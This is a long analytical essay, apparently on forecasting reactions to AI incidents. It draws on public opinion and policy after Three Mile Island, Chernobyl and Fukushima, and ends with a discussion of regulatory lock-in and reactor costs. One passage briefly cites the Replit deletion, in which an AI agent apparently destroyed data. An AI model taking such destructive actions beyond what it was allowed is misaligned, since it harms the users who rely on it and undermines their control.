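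The panels also cast doubt on asking people what they used to think, as WIN-Gallup did. In the Dutch study, the change people reported was only weakly related to the change in their answers. Latré and colleagues suspected that their poll overstated the fall, because the interviewer reminded people of the accident before asking about their earlier views. Bauer and colleagues also think that people exaggerate how much their views have changed. Yet when they used polls from before and after Fukushima in 23 countries, they estimated that support among people with an opinion fell by about nine points, twice the recalled fall of 4.5 points. The two sets of countries differ, so this doesn't prove that people underestimated the change, but the fall may have been larger than they recalled.

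### Why the same accident had different effects

After Chernobyl, opinion shifted most where the most radiation fell. Hohenemser and Renn compared each country's average dose with the rise in opposition and found a correlation of 0.82 just after the accident and 0.79 a year later. The average Austrian could expect a dose of 1.9 millisieverts from the accident over 50 years, and the average American 0.004. The correlation suggests that the public responded roughly in proportion to the danger, even if many people overestimated its size.

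But opposition also rose more where governments did more to reduce people's exposure, for example by restricting contaminated food. People may have been reacting to the fallout, the official warnings or both, and public alarm may have prompted some of the measures. The sociologists Ruud Koopmans and Jan Willem Duyvendak argued in 1995 that European reactions to Chernobyl did not depend on how badly the fallout affected each country. Either claim could be a result of the researchers' choices, because there are so few countries to compare and several ways to measure both exposure and reaction.

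Most of the countries in the WIN-Gallup poll received almost no fallout from Fukushima, and studies disagree about how distance from the accident affected support for nuclear power. In *Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2013) found that support fell more in countries farther from the accident. Latré and colleagues reanalysed the same poll and found that support fell more in countries closer to it, but this result disappeared when they excluded China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam. Bauer and colleagues used different polls and found no reliable effect of distance.

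Kim and colleagues had also concluded that people reacted less strongly in countries that got a larger share of their electricity from nuclear power, and more strongly where governments pressured the media. Neither result held in the reanalysis. Support seemed to fall further in countries that were building new reactors, but only if the sample included China and Russia. I would not adjust a forecast for any of these factors.

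**Earlier reactions.** A country's reaction to Chernobyl was a much better guide to its reaction to Fukushima. Bauer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between the two shifts in opinion across 11 countries. They attribute it to cultural memory, the images and stories a country already has for making sense of a nuclear accident. Other lasting differences between countries, such as the strength of their anti-nuclear movements, could produce the same correlation.

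With only 11 countries, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.96. Italy reacted most strongly to both accidents, and a single extreme case can raise a correlation considerably. Reactions to Three Mile Island were almost unrelated to reactions to either later accident. I would still look up a country's response to the last comparable event first.

People tend to interpret an accident in line with what they already believe. Poortinga (2014) summarises research by the psychologist Dick Eiser and colleagues in which supporters of nuclear power saw Chernobyl as an isolated event, while opponents took it as proof that the technology was inherently unsafe.

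Hohenemser and Renn describe how the share of people who are undecided could affect the size and duration of a shift in opinion. Undecided people who turn against nuclear power become committed to their new view and keep it. Some supporters waver, then support it again if the accident doesn't affect them personally. Opponents become more certain. A country with many undecided people should therefore have a large and lasting shift, while support should recover more in a country where most people have made up their minds.

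Greece and Yugoslavia fit this account. As many as 30% of people there had no opinion before Chernobyl, and opposition rose sharply. Finland fits less well. Fewer than 5% of people there were undecided, yet opposition still rose by about 30 points, perhaps because Finland received a good deal of fallout. Renn also used the theory to predict little long-term effect in the United States, because it had received hardly any fallout and most Americans had firm views. Rosa's figures suggest that this prediction was wrong.

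Within West Germany and the United States, people who had confidence in public institutions tended to have more confidence in nuclear power. But when Chernobyl reactions are compared between West Germany and France, the less trusting public reacted less strongly. About 60% of West Germans found their government and its nuclear research centres at least partly trustworthy as sources on the accident, while 63% of people in France thought the government was not telling the truth. Opposition to nuclear power rose by only 12 points in France and by considerably more in West Germany.

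This may be partly because people could trust both sides. Almost a third of West Germans trusted both the official bodies and their anti-nuclear critics, a quarter trusted only the critics, and a fifth trusted only the officials. Trust in the government does little to maintain support for a technology if people also believe those who want to abolish it. Trust is therefore more useful for predicting which people in a country will turn against a technology than for ranking countries. After an AI incident, it would make sense to ask people separately how much they trust the developer, the regulator and independent critics.

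**Parties and movements.** The Dutch held a general election weeks after Chernobyl, and the parties opposed to nuclear energy tried to make it a bigger issue in the campaign. The campaign is a plausible reason for the lasting shift in the Netherlands, though its effect can't be separated from the accident's by looking at one country. In West Germany, the Green Party was an ally of the anti-nuclear movement. The French movement had no party behind it, even though the French public was about as favourable to nuclear power as the West German public.

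Party cues can also move opinion without an accident. Between 2015 and 2016, support for nuclear energy in Gallup's annual poll fell from 51% to 44%, and opposition rose from 43% to 54%, according to the news site Common Dreams (2016). It was the first majority against nuclear energy since Gallup began asking in 1994. Support fell by 15 points among Republicans and by 8 among Democrats, so partisan loyalty did not prevent a decline in either party. Support's lead over opposition fell by 18 points in a year without a major accident, compared with 15 points on Harris's question after Fukushima.

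### Did dread predict who changed their mind?

A direct test of whether dread explains lost support would measure how much people dread nuclear power before an accident and then see whose support falls. The closest evidence is from Switzerland, where Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller (2014), in *Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power*, interviewed 561 people about 15 months before Fukushima and 20 months after it. Some supporters became opponents, mainly because they now saw fewer benefits in nuclear power. On average, people also saw somewhat more risk after the accident, but that change didn't explain why those supporters became opponents.

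Perceived danger played a larger role in the Dutch panel. After Chernobyl, people thought a catastrophe at a Dutch plant was far more likely than before, and their estimates kept rising until the end of 1987. These estimates also became more closely linked with their overall attitudes. The perceived benefits didn't change at first, then declined.

The two studies may not conflict. Chernobyl was the much worse accident, and the second Swiss interview came after more than a year of public debate over whether the country needed its reactors. People who hear that wind and solar power could replace a reactor may stop wanting it without becoming more afraid of it. The Dutch data also suggest that fear rose at once and doubts about the benefits followed.

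Dread may also be a poor predictor of who switches sides for a statistical reason. Suppose that 90% of the people who dread reactors most already oppose them, compared with 30% of the people who dread them least. At most 10% of the first group can become opponents, compared with up to 70% of the second. Most of the converts could then have low dread scores, even if dread makes people oppose reactors. A dread score taken before an accident is a reasonable guide to the level of opposition, but it may not predict the change well.

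If the Swiss result carries over to AI, a chatbot that people find indispensable might keep most of its support after an alarming incident, but one with many good substitutes might not.

### What brought support back

Support recovered quickly in many countries after Fukushima. NS Energy reports an Ipsos poll in which support had improved in 21 of 24 countries since April 2011. In the United States, supporters' lead over opponents had grown by 36 points. Support fell in the other three countries, by 10 points in Japan, 8 in Poland and 6 in Spain. Ipsos took its baseline just after the accident, so the poll measures the rebound from that low point but doesn't show whether support had returned to its level before the accident.

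American support for nuclear energy fell and then recovered between 2004 and 2022. *Public: Nuclear Plants OK, but Not Around Here* (Carlson, 2004) reports that Gallup found 56% in favour and 39% against, seven years before Fukushima. Support reached its low of 44% in 2016, five years after the accident, and Gallup's 2019 poll found Americans evenly divided, at 49% each. *Record High Public Support for Nuclear Energy* (Bisconti, 2022) reports that a May 2022 survey found more Americans in favour than any other Bisconti survey since 1983.

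Ann Bisconti, whose firm polls for the nuclear industry, cites climate change, new reactor designs and worries about energy supply as background to the 2022 record. The later *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, from her firm Bisconti Research, reports that Americans' confidence in the safety of nuclear plants stayed high until 2014, then declined until 2021. The firm gives a similar explanation for the decline, arguing that Fukushima stopped most plans for new plants and left solar and wind power to dominate discussion of climate change.

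This interpretation comes from people with an interest in the answer, and polls of this kind can't establish causes, but it agrees with the Swiss result. If people had come back to nuclear power because they had forgotten the accident, we would expect support to recover gradually, starting soon after 2011. Instead, American support was lowest five years later, and it reached its record high when people had new reasons to want the electricity.

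The longer history is also evidence against the idea that acceptance recovers simply because people forget. Bauer and colleagues found that acceptance declined in many countries from the 1970s to the late 1980s, recovered slowly until 2010 and fell again after Fukushima. During much of the recovery, governments and the industry promoted nuclear power as a way to limit global warming. But in a March 1999 poll, 55% of Americans still opposed using it for that purpose. The same argument worked in 2022, a generation later, so a forecaster can't assume that the public will forgive a useful technology within a predictable time.

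### Ranges for a forecast

I would start from these ranges for the percentage of people who support a technology after a *major* accident. They are judgements based on the figures above, not statistical estimates.

| Situation | First fall in support | Share of the fall left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Accident abroad, almost no physical exposure | 0 to 10 points, most likely about 5 | None to all of it, most likely half |
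| Accident at home, or exposure from one abroad | 10 to 30 points, most likely about 15 | A third to all of it, most likely half |

The estimate of half comes from Three Mile Island, where supporters had still not regained just over half of their lost lead after nine months, and from the 11 countries that Hohenemser and Renn compared after Chernobyl. In Yugoslavia, two thirds of the rise in opposition remained. The range is wide because West German opinion recovered completely within a year of Three Mile Island, while the Dutch were more hostile to nuclear power 19 months after Chernobyl than one month after. The record beyond two years is too inconsistent to support a range.

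A forecaster could move towards the upper end if the same public reacted strongly to the last comparable incident or if many people are undecided. They could expect the change to last longer if a party or movement is ready to campaign on the issue or, given what happened in the autumn of 1979, if an official inquiry has yet to report. These adjustments should be small, because each is based on evidence from a few countries.

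Opinion also moves when there is no accident. Gallup's seven-point fall in 2016 is larger than the typical fall in the first row of the table. If support for a technology is five points lower a year after an incident, the incident may not have contributed to the drop.

Even these wide ranges probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. Bauer and colleagues have polls from 32 countries on Fukushima, but these all measure reactions to one accident. There are only three accidents from which to predict how much the next one will move opinion. If the next accident is of the same kind as these three, the shift it causes is equally likely to have any of the four ranks by size. There is therefore a 50% chance that it will be smaller or larger than all three earlier shifts, even before allowing for the differences between a reactor and an AI system.

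The sample also includes only well-remembered accidents. It leaves out the Idaho army reactor accident and the many smaller failures that pollsters didn't ask about. Most AI incidents will resemble the ones left out. Pew's measure of American concern about AI barely moved between 2023 and 2026, despite the Replit deletion and the first widely reported suicides linked to chatbots. Unless an incident scores near the top of the sheet, the best forecast is almost no change in national opinion.

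## Predicting what governments will do

Even a large fall in public support is a poor predictor of government action. British support for generating more nuclear power almost halved after Chernobyl, yet within a year Margaret Thatcher's government approved a new reactor, Sizewell B.

Governments can also make new rules without public alarm. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks and accidentally set fire to the foam around electrical cables. The fire burned for about seven hours and disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling. Few Americans outside the industry took much notice, but engineers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did, and the agency issued new fire rules in 1980.

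### Focusing events and ready-made proposals

Some accidents become focusing events, which push an issue up the political agenda. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out when this happens. He defines a focusing event as sudden, rare and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. The harm must fall on a particular place or group, and officials must learn of the event at about the same time as the public. The timing matters because officials who hear of a problem first can settle it quietly with the industry before campaigners can make use of the news.

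John Kingdon, whose 1984 book made the idea of focusing events well known, also counted symbols and politicians' personal experiences as focusing events. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) suggests that tying an event to one place and time makes its causes somewhat less ambiguous. Many AI incidents would fail this stricter test. A flawed model can do harm in fifty countries over several months, and its developer may know about a break-in weeks before anyone else.

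Kingdon argued that an event rarely produces a policy by itself. He described three streams that run mostly independently: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists work on, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. A new policy becomes likely when someone joins all three, but the chance usually passes quickly. Good laws take a long time to draft, so politicians tend to use an existing proposal, even one written for a different problem.

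The tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill legislation for 14 years, but it passed a law the next year. Birkland attributes this to outrage over the highly visible damage. The Three Mile Island accident had less concrete results, because its effects were intangible and the politics of nuclear power were already polarised.

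Proposals were also ready before the Chernobyl accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting accidents and on emergency help in 1984 and 1985. Governments adopted treaties on both subjects in September 1986, five months after the accident.

### The first two years

**United States.** Two weeks after Three Mile Island, President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. That October, the commission blamed people and organisations more than equipment. It called for better operator training and for a single administrator to replace the five commissioners who ran the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Carter kept five commissioners but replaced the chairman and gave the post more power. The regulator stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980, then ordered more than a hundred changes to equipment,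 control rooms, training and emergency plans.

*The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) describes the aftermath of the Three Mile Island accident as a de facto moratorium on new plants. Utilities cancelled 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. But demand for electricity was already growing more slowly than utilities had planned, and they had ordered their last new reactor of the century in 1978, the year before the accident. The accident probably hastened a decline that had already begun.

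The industry moved faster than the government. In December 1979 the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced operators from other companies to inspect each plant. INPO reports its ratings to the companies' chief executives but not to the public, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance premiums. The utilities had a strong motive, since another accident at any plant could have led to closures everywhere. *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 opinion article by Bhardwaj, recommends the nuclear industry's self-regulation to AI companies because one company's mistake could likewise harm the others. However, AI companies compete for the same customers, while most American utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies and lost little by sharing what they knew.

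Germany responded to Fukushima by returning to a nine-year-old policy of phasing out nuclear power, though critics often call the response a panic. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had passed the phase-out law in 2002, but in autumn 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. Three days after the Fukushima accident began, it suspended the extension and ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut down. An eighth was already offline and never restarted. Thirteen days after the suspension, Merkel's party lost control of Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for 58 years, and a Green became its premier. At the end of June, parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. Poberejsky and Gex point out that the vote came well before any major inquiry into the accident had reported.

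Japan's reactors have to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and after the Fukushima accident local leaders would not agree to restarts. The last working reactor stopped in May 2012, and only two came back that summer. In September a new Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced an agency that had belonged to the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear power. No law required the shutdown, which happened largely because nobody with the power to end it did so. A forecaster should therefore find out what happens after an incident if no one makes a decision.

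France had 43 reactors before Chernobyl and kept building afterwards until it had 58. After Fukushima, its regulator required stronger backup power and cooling, and emergency teams able to reach any plant within a day. François Hollande won the presidency in May 2012 after promising to cut nuclear power's share of electricity from about three quarters to half by 2025. But no French reactor closed in the first two years, even though most of the public opposed building new ones.

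### Testing the charge of overreaction

To apply the stricter definition of overreaction, we need to know how large a response was. Economists have estimated what some of these responses cost.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) trained a machine learning model on data from German power plants between 2010 and 2019. The model predicted each plant's hourly output from electricity demand, fuel prices, renewable generation and grid limits. They ran it with and without the nuclear closures and found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables. They estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from air pollution deaths. Their 2019 working paper had estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year and a cost of $12 billion.

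A rough calculation shows how large the benefits of the closures would have to be to justify them. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years and had two accidents with large releases of radioactive material, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or one per 7,000 reactor-years. At that rate, ten German reactors would have such an accident once in 700 years. Keeping them closed for that long at €5 billion a year would cost €3.5 trillion, more than Germany's economic output in 2011 and about 20 times the Japanese government's 2016 estimate of what Fukushima cost. Even if German reactors were three times as dangerous as the world's record implied, avoiding one accident would have to be worth almost €1.2 trillion. The calculation leaves out the cost of nuclear waste and the value of peace of mind, but it supports Jarvis and colleagues' conclusion that the closures were hard to justify.

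The estimate assumes that the reactors would otherwise have kept running. Several of the oldest were already due to close within a few years under the 2002 law, so part of the harm should be attributed to that earlier decision. The estimate also depends on what replaced the reactors. If Germany had closed coal plants first, most of the extra deaths would not have occurred.

In 2015, 81% of Germans still supported the phase-out. In *Out of phase*, Deschenes (2022) suggests that a reactor accident is easy to picture, while nobody can trace a particular air pollution death to a particular power station.

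When fossil fuels replaced nuclear power in Japan, electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) compared regions to estimate how much the higher prices cut electricity use, and how many more people died in very cold weather as a result. They estimated about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28% of the population. If the rest of the country responded the same way, the total would be about 4,600.

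Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) compare this with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation, a total of 1,362. The national estimate is far higher than that total, and is still higher even with the later count of more than 2,300 deaths from the disruption in place of the 1,232. The estimate for the 21 cities alone is slightly below 1,362, so the claim that the shutdown killed more people than the accident depends on extending the result to the whole country. The claim also depends on the shutdown having caused the whole price rise, although imported fuel became more expensive for other reasons too. And the government could have kept the reactors off while helping poorer households pay for heating.

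The largest estimate is of the years of life lost because nuclear plants were not built after Chernobyl. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary paper, compares how fast the number of reactors grew in 34 countries before and after the accident. Growth fell by about 0.3 reactors per country per year, which comes to 389 missing reactors over 38 years (0.301 × 34 × 38). The paper also uses satellite measurements of how much cleaner the air around cities became when a nearby nuclear plant opened, and estimates that each plant saved about 816,000 years of life. Multiplying the two gives about 318 million lost years.

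This assumes that growth would have continued at its earlier pace and that Chernobyl caused the whole slowdown, and neither is likely. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, so growth in the United States would have stopped by the 1990s even without Chernobyl. Another reason is that, according to a study described by IIIEE, an environmental institute at Lund University, almost every large or rich country with fast-growing demand for electricity already had reactors by the 1990s, except for some with huge fossil fuel reserves. The multiplication may also inflate the answer, because it applies a per-plant health benefit to 389 reactors, and many plants have several reactors. Makarin and colleagues warn against taking the figure literally, and they could not put a value on the meltdowns that a smaller industry avoided.

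Poberejsky and Gex go further, attributing 2.3 million premature deaths in the United States to the reaction to Three Mile Island. They compared the United States with a weighted mix of other nuclear nations and concluded that it could have had 200 more reactors. They also assumed that the lost research would have made reactors about three times as powerful. The German and Japanese estimates deserve much more weight, because Germany and Japan shut down reactors that already existed.

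### Underreaction before the accidents

Governments and companies also did too little, often while the warnings were still easy to act on. At Browns Ferry, workers had put out a similar candle fire two days before the major one. The major fire showed that a single cause could disable several safety systems at once, and the operators saved the core by improvising with pumps that were not part of the emergency system. The new rules dealt mainly with cables and fire barriers. Four years later, the operators at Three Mile Island were still poorly prepared for a combination of failures that their training had not covered.

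The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in September 1977 was a closer match. That reactor was running at only 9% of full power and the operators closed off the leak after about 20 minutes, so the fuel was unharmed. The engineer at the company that designed the reactor and a federal inspector named James Creswell both tried to get the problem taken seriously. Creswell finally met two of the regulator's five commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island.

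The warnings before the Fukushima accident included numerical estimates. In 2002, a Japanese government panel estimated a chance of about 6% that a large tsunami earthquake would occur off any given stretch of the north-eastern coast within 30 years. In 2008, engineers at the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), used the panel's work to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi. The ground there was 10 metres above the sea, and the backup generators were in unsealed basements. TEPCO asked for more research and gave the 15.7-metre estimate to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

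A 6% chance in 30 years is roughly one in 500 a year. Even if TEPCO's managers thought the panel had only a one in ten chance of being right, the risk would still have been one in 5,000 a year. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that the accident would cost about €175 billion, which makes the expected loss €35 million a year. Watertight doors and a few generators on higher ground would probably have cost less than ten years of expected losses. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and faced waves of similar height, but it stood higher and shut down safely. A Japanese inquiry concluded that the Fukushima accident "could and should have been foreseen and prevented".

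Saarinen (2026), in *Invisible Risk*, sees the same suppression of warnings in today's AI industry and recommends mandatory incident reporting. But anyone who looks back from a disaster will nearly always find a warning. American plants sent their regulator thousands of event reports in the late 1970s, and most did not foreshadow an accident. To show that officials were negligent, one also has to show that they could have told the important reports from the rest. This is easy for the tsunami calculation, which concerned a specific plant and a known weakness. It is harder for Davis-Besse, although two people did recognize its importance.

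Some of the reforms that followed reorganised the regulator more than they improved safety. One gave the American regulator's chairman more power, which settled who was in charge in an emergency, but internal reviews later found that the agency still failed to inspect some plants and lacked the technical knowledge to decide what needed changing. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, leaving less than a centimetre of lining to hold in the pressure. The regulator had allowed the owner to delay the inspection that revealed the damage.

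### Did American plants become safer?

The plants probably did become safer. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year around 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Poberejsky and Gex report that the plants produced only about 60% of their maximum output until 1985 and about 90% by 2000. A badly run plant rarely reaches 90%, although an owner can raise output temporarily by delaying repairs. Makarin and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Catherine Hausman, which found no detectable loss of safety after electricity markets opened to competition and owners had more to gain from keeping plants running.

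This evidence doesn't separate the effect of the new rules from the effects of INPO or ordinary experience, and it doesn't measure the chance of a meltdown. The absence of another American meltdown is weaker evidence that plants became safer than it seems. Someone who had raised their estimate of the meltdown rate ninefold after Three Mile Island would still have been very unsure of the true rate. On that person's assumptions, the chance of no meltdown in the roughly 4,500 reactor-years since then was about 30%, even if no plant had improved.

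Makarin and colleagues think the slowdown in building reactors made nuclear power in democracies more dangerous. After Chernobyl, the average age of reactors in democracies rose by almost four years relative to reactors elsewhere, and older reactors have more accidents. But they predicted risk from a reactor's age and generation, so their estimates can't account for better training or management at an old plant. Their result still shows how opposition to new reactors can prolong the use of old ones. A ban on new AI models could have a similar effect if it left companies relying on older models with known flaws.

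### What decides the direction

*Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) found only a handful of statistical studies of how accidents change nuclear policy, so forecasters must rely mostly on comparisons like these.

| Case | Main substitute | Proposal already available | Next major vote | Decision within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1979 | Coal | Fixes to equipment and training | President, after 19 months | Stricter rules, most plants stay open |
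| Britain, 1986 | Coal | Sizewell B | Parliament, after 14 months | New reactor approved |
| Germany, 2011 | Coal, imports and renewables | The 2002 phase-out | State election, after 16 days | Eight reactors closed, the rest by 2022 |
| Japan, 2011 | Imported gas and oil | None needed to keep reactors off | Parliament, after 21 months | Nearly all reactors offline |
| France, 2011 | Very little | Safety upgrades | President, after 14 months | Reactors stay on, with upgrades |

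A government can shut down a technology more easily when it has a substitute. France could not easily have replaced its reactors, which supplied three quarters of its electricity. Ukraine still gets more than half of its electricity from reactors, and the Kennan Institute observes that countries nearer to Chernobyl seem less affected by its memory. Qian (2023) reports in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* that construction slowed more in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves.

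The owners of substitutes may also benefit from an accident. Makarin and colleagues found that American fossil fuel companies' campaign donations rose by about 40% relative to other companies' in the 1986 election cycle, though this was only marginally significant. After Chernobyl, politicians who received more of this money were also more likely to vote against nuclear power when the vote was close. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions each gave about one and a half more anti-nuclear speeches a year, while the average member gave one every four years. The extra speeches began in 1987, as a general election approached.

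**Elections.** Those speeches did not stop Sizewell B. The miners' allies were in opposition, and Thatcher's government wanted nuclear power partly because it would weaken the coal unions. An election seems to matter most when the governing party could lose votes to a rival with a clear position on the technology, as in Baden-Württemberg. If the government's supporters favour the technology, a close election may change little.

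**Trust.** The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that Chernobyl, and later Fukushima, led the public to associate nuclear accidents with corruption, secrecy and too few people making the decisions. This distrust may affect which remedy people will accept. Stricter inspections could satisfy people who blame the company but trust the regulator. Those who trust neither may doubt that more inspections would help and prefer closure, because anyone can check it. Japan fits this account, since the old regulator had lost its credibility and local leaders would not accept its assurances.

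**Ready proposals** are the easiest of the four to observe before an AI incident. A forecaster can list existing bills, draft standards and emergency powers, who sponsors each one, and how long it would take to come into force. After a serious incident, governments are more likely to use something on that list than to write a law from scratch, and what they use may address a different danger from the one that caused the harm.

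## Judging whether new rules will be hard to undo

In May 2012 Japan had no reactors running and Germany still had nine. By early 2026 Japan had restarted 15, while Germany had closed its last one and was tearing plants down. A forecast of a government's response to an accident therefore also has to cover how easily a later government could reverse it, because a slightly excessive rule that lasts 40 years may do more harm than a clumsy one that lasts a month.

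### Telling lock-in from a rule that works

Regulatory lock-in happens when a rule or ban made after an accident stays in force after the reasons for it have weakened, because it has become hard to undo. An old rule is not necessarily locked in. American regulators have required containment buildings for decades, and the one at Three Mile Island held during the accident there. Officials writing the rules from scratch today would require them again.

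One test is whether officials would adopt the rule now if nobody had yet acted on it. If they would, the rule lasts because it works. If not, the next question is how hard it would be to reverse.

Suppose a country closes a reactor that could have run for another 20 years and was worth €100 million a year to society, after allowing for the risk of an accident. While the plant is intact, restarting it would cost €1 billion and bring €2 billion in benefits. After demolition, a replacement would cost €10 billion and have to run for a century to repay that, so the closure is permanent even though nobody would order it again.

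### How a decision hardens

Safety requirements are easier to add than to remove, because people may blame an official who drops a rule before an accident, but few will notice if an official keeps a useless one. Meltdowns are also too rare to show within a career whether dropping a rule was safe. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, cites a count by the energy analyst Charles Komanoff, who found that the number of guides to acceptable design and construction from the American regulator grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island.

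Some requirements can tighten without anyone rewriting them. For 50 years, American nuclear plants and hospitals have had to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the legal limits. When shielding gets cheaper, a lower dose becomes reasonably achievable. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reported in July that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposes to drop this principle but keep the limits.

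Skills and suppliers disappear when nobody builds reactors. No new American reactor entered service between 1996 and 2016. The two reactors completed since then, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost about $35 billion. According to an Energy Department report that Pielke cites, some components failed 40% to 80% of their tests, and the workforce lacked experience after a 30-year break. The second reactor cost less than the first, so builders can relearn if someone pays for it.

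Investors also remember rules that changed halfway through a project. In 1971 a court decision about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland forced new environmental rules on 88 reactors that were already in permitting, construction or licensing. Changes like this can require builders to tear out finished work, and even without rework, delay is expensive. If a company borrows $1 billion at 10% interest and spends it evenly during construction, the plant costs about $1.35 billion after six years of building and almost $2 billion after 13. Lenders may stay away even after a rule is repealed, because the next government could restore it.

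Rules can also be harder to undo when the agency in charge of them is responsible only for safety. Such an agency counts the deaths a reactor might cause but not those from the coal plant that replaces it, so its staff could do their jobs perfectly and never find a reason to reconsider a rule. Congress tried to correct this in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission statement so that regulation does not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. Combining regulation with promotion has its own dangers, as Japan found when its regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

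Physical dismantling is the simplest mechanism and the hardest to reverse. Repealing a law can be quick, but it doesn't restore a reactor vessel that a demolition crew has cut up.

### Did Three Mile Island end American reactor building?

In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Ted Nordhaus tells the common story that after the Three Mile Island accident, delays grew, costs "went through the roof" for the third of the American fleet then under construction, and the country stopped building reactors. If this is right, one accident that killed nobody at the time kept the industry from building for decades.

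The Three Mile Island accident doesn't explain the decline in American reactor orders well. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found in *Three Mile Island* that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by then.

*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011), an earlier version of the argument, describes what else was going wrong. Electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, then slowed to around 3%. Over ten years, demand nearly doubles at 7% but rises by only about a third at 3%, so a utility that had expected the old rate needed only about a third of the expansion it had planned. Utilities usually kept 15% to 20% more capacity than their peak demand required, but by 1975 they had 35% more, and the surplus stayed at 30% or above until at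 least 1984. Interest rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981. Some builders had also started construction with as little as a tenth of the design finished.

The accident may still have hurt the industry. Sixty percent of the cancellations came after it, and a utility already short of money might have finished a plant if new safety rules hadn't raised the cost of building it. But the accident caused at most 60% of the cancellations, and probably far fewer, because weak demand and high interest rates would have ended some of those projects anyway.

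If reactors became expensive everywhere, an American accident is a poor explanation for the rise. In a 2016 paper, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Nordhaus collected "overnight" construction costs, which leave out interest, for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises the paper. The United States was an outlier, as costs rose more gently in most of the other countries and fell in South Korea.

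Pielke gives their figures for the American plants under construction in 1979. The median plant cost 2.8 times as much and took 2.2 times as long to build as those finished before the accident. The comparison probably overstates the accident's effect, since the same plants also had to meet most of the 122 guides added between 1971 and 1978. The effect also varied by plant. St. Lucie 2 in Florida, which was under construction in 1979, took six years and cost $3,100 per kilowatt, while the most expensive plants cost nearly $11,000.

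Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, pointed out that South Korea was the only one of the original paper's seven countries where costs fell in the modern era, and that its figures were unaudited and came from the company that runs the reactors. They agreed that Three Mile Island raised costs, but warned against overstating its effect. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, objected that the original paper left out interest, which by its own account averaged 46% of the upfront cost of an American reactor. More than 97% of the 180 reactors in their own sample went over budget.

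Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, answered that interest rates and financing differ so much between countries and decades that they hide any trend in the cost of construction itself. They also said the critics had confused overruns with rising costs, though a plant can go over budget and still cost less than the one before it.

Leaving interest out of construction costs is reasonable when comparing how well countries build reactors. It is a bad choice for measuring the effect of an accident, because delay, which adds interest, is one of the main ways that new rules hurt a project. The South Korean figures are also too uncertain to prove much by themselves. The safer conclusion is that costs rose in several countries that had no comparable accident, including France and West Germany, but rose much faster in the United States.

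Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, broke down the cost of one standard American design into 61 cost categories. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the cost increase came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than from materials, equipment and the labour of installing them. Pielke links this growth to changing regulation. Eash-Gates and colleagues quote a government account that lists new rules as a cause, but also constant redesign, poor planning and low morale.

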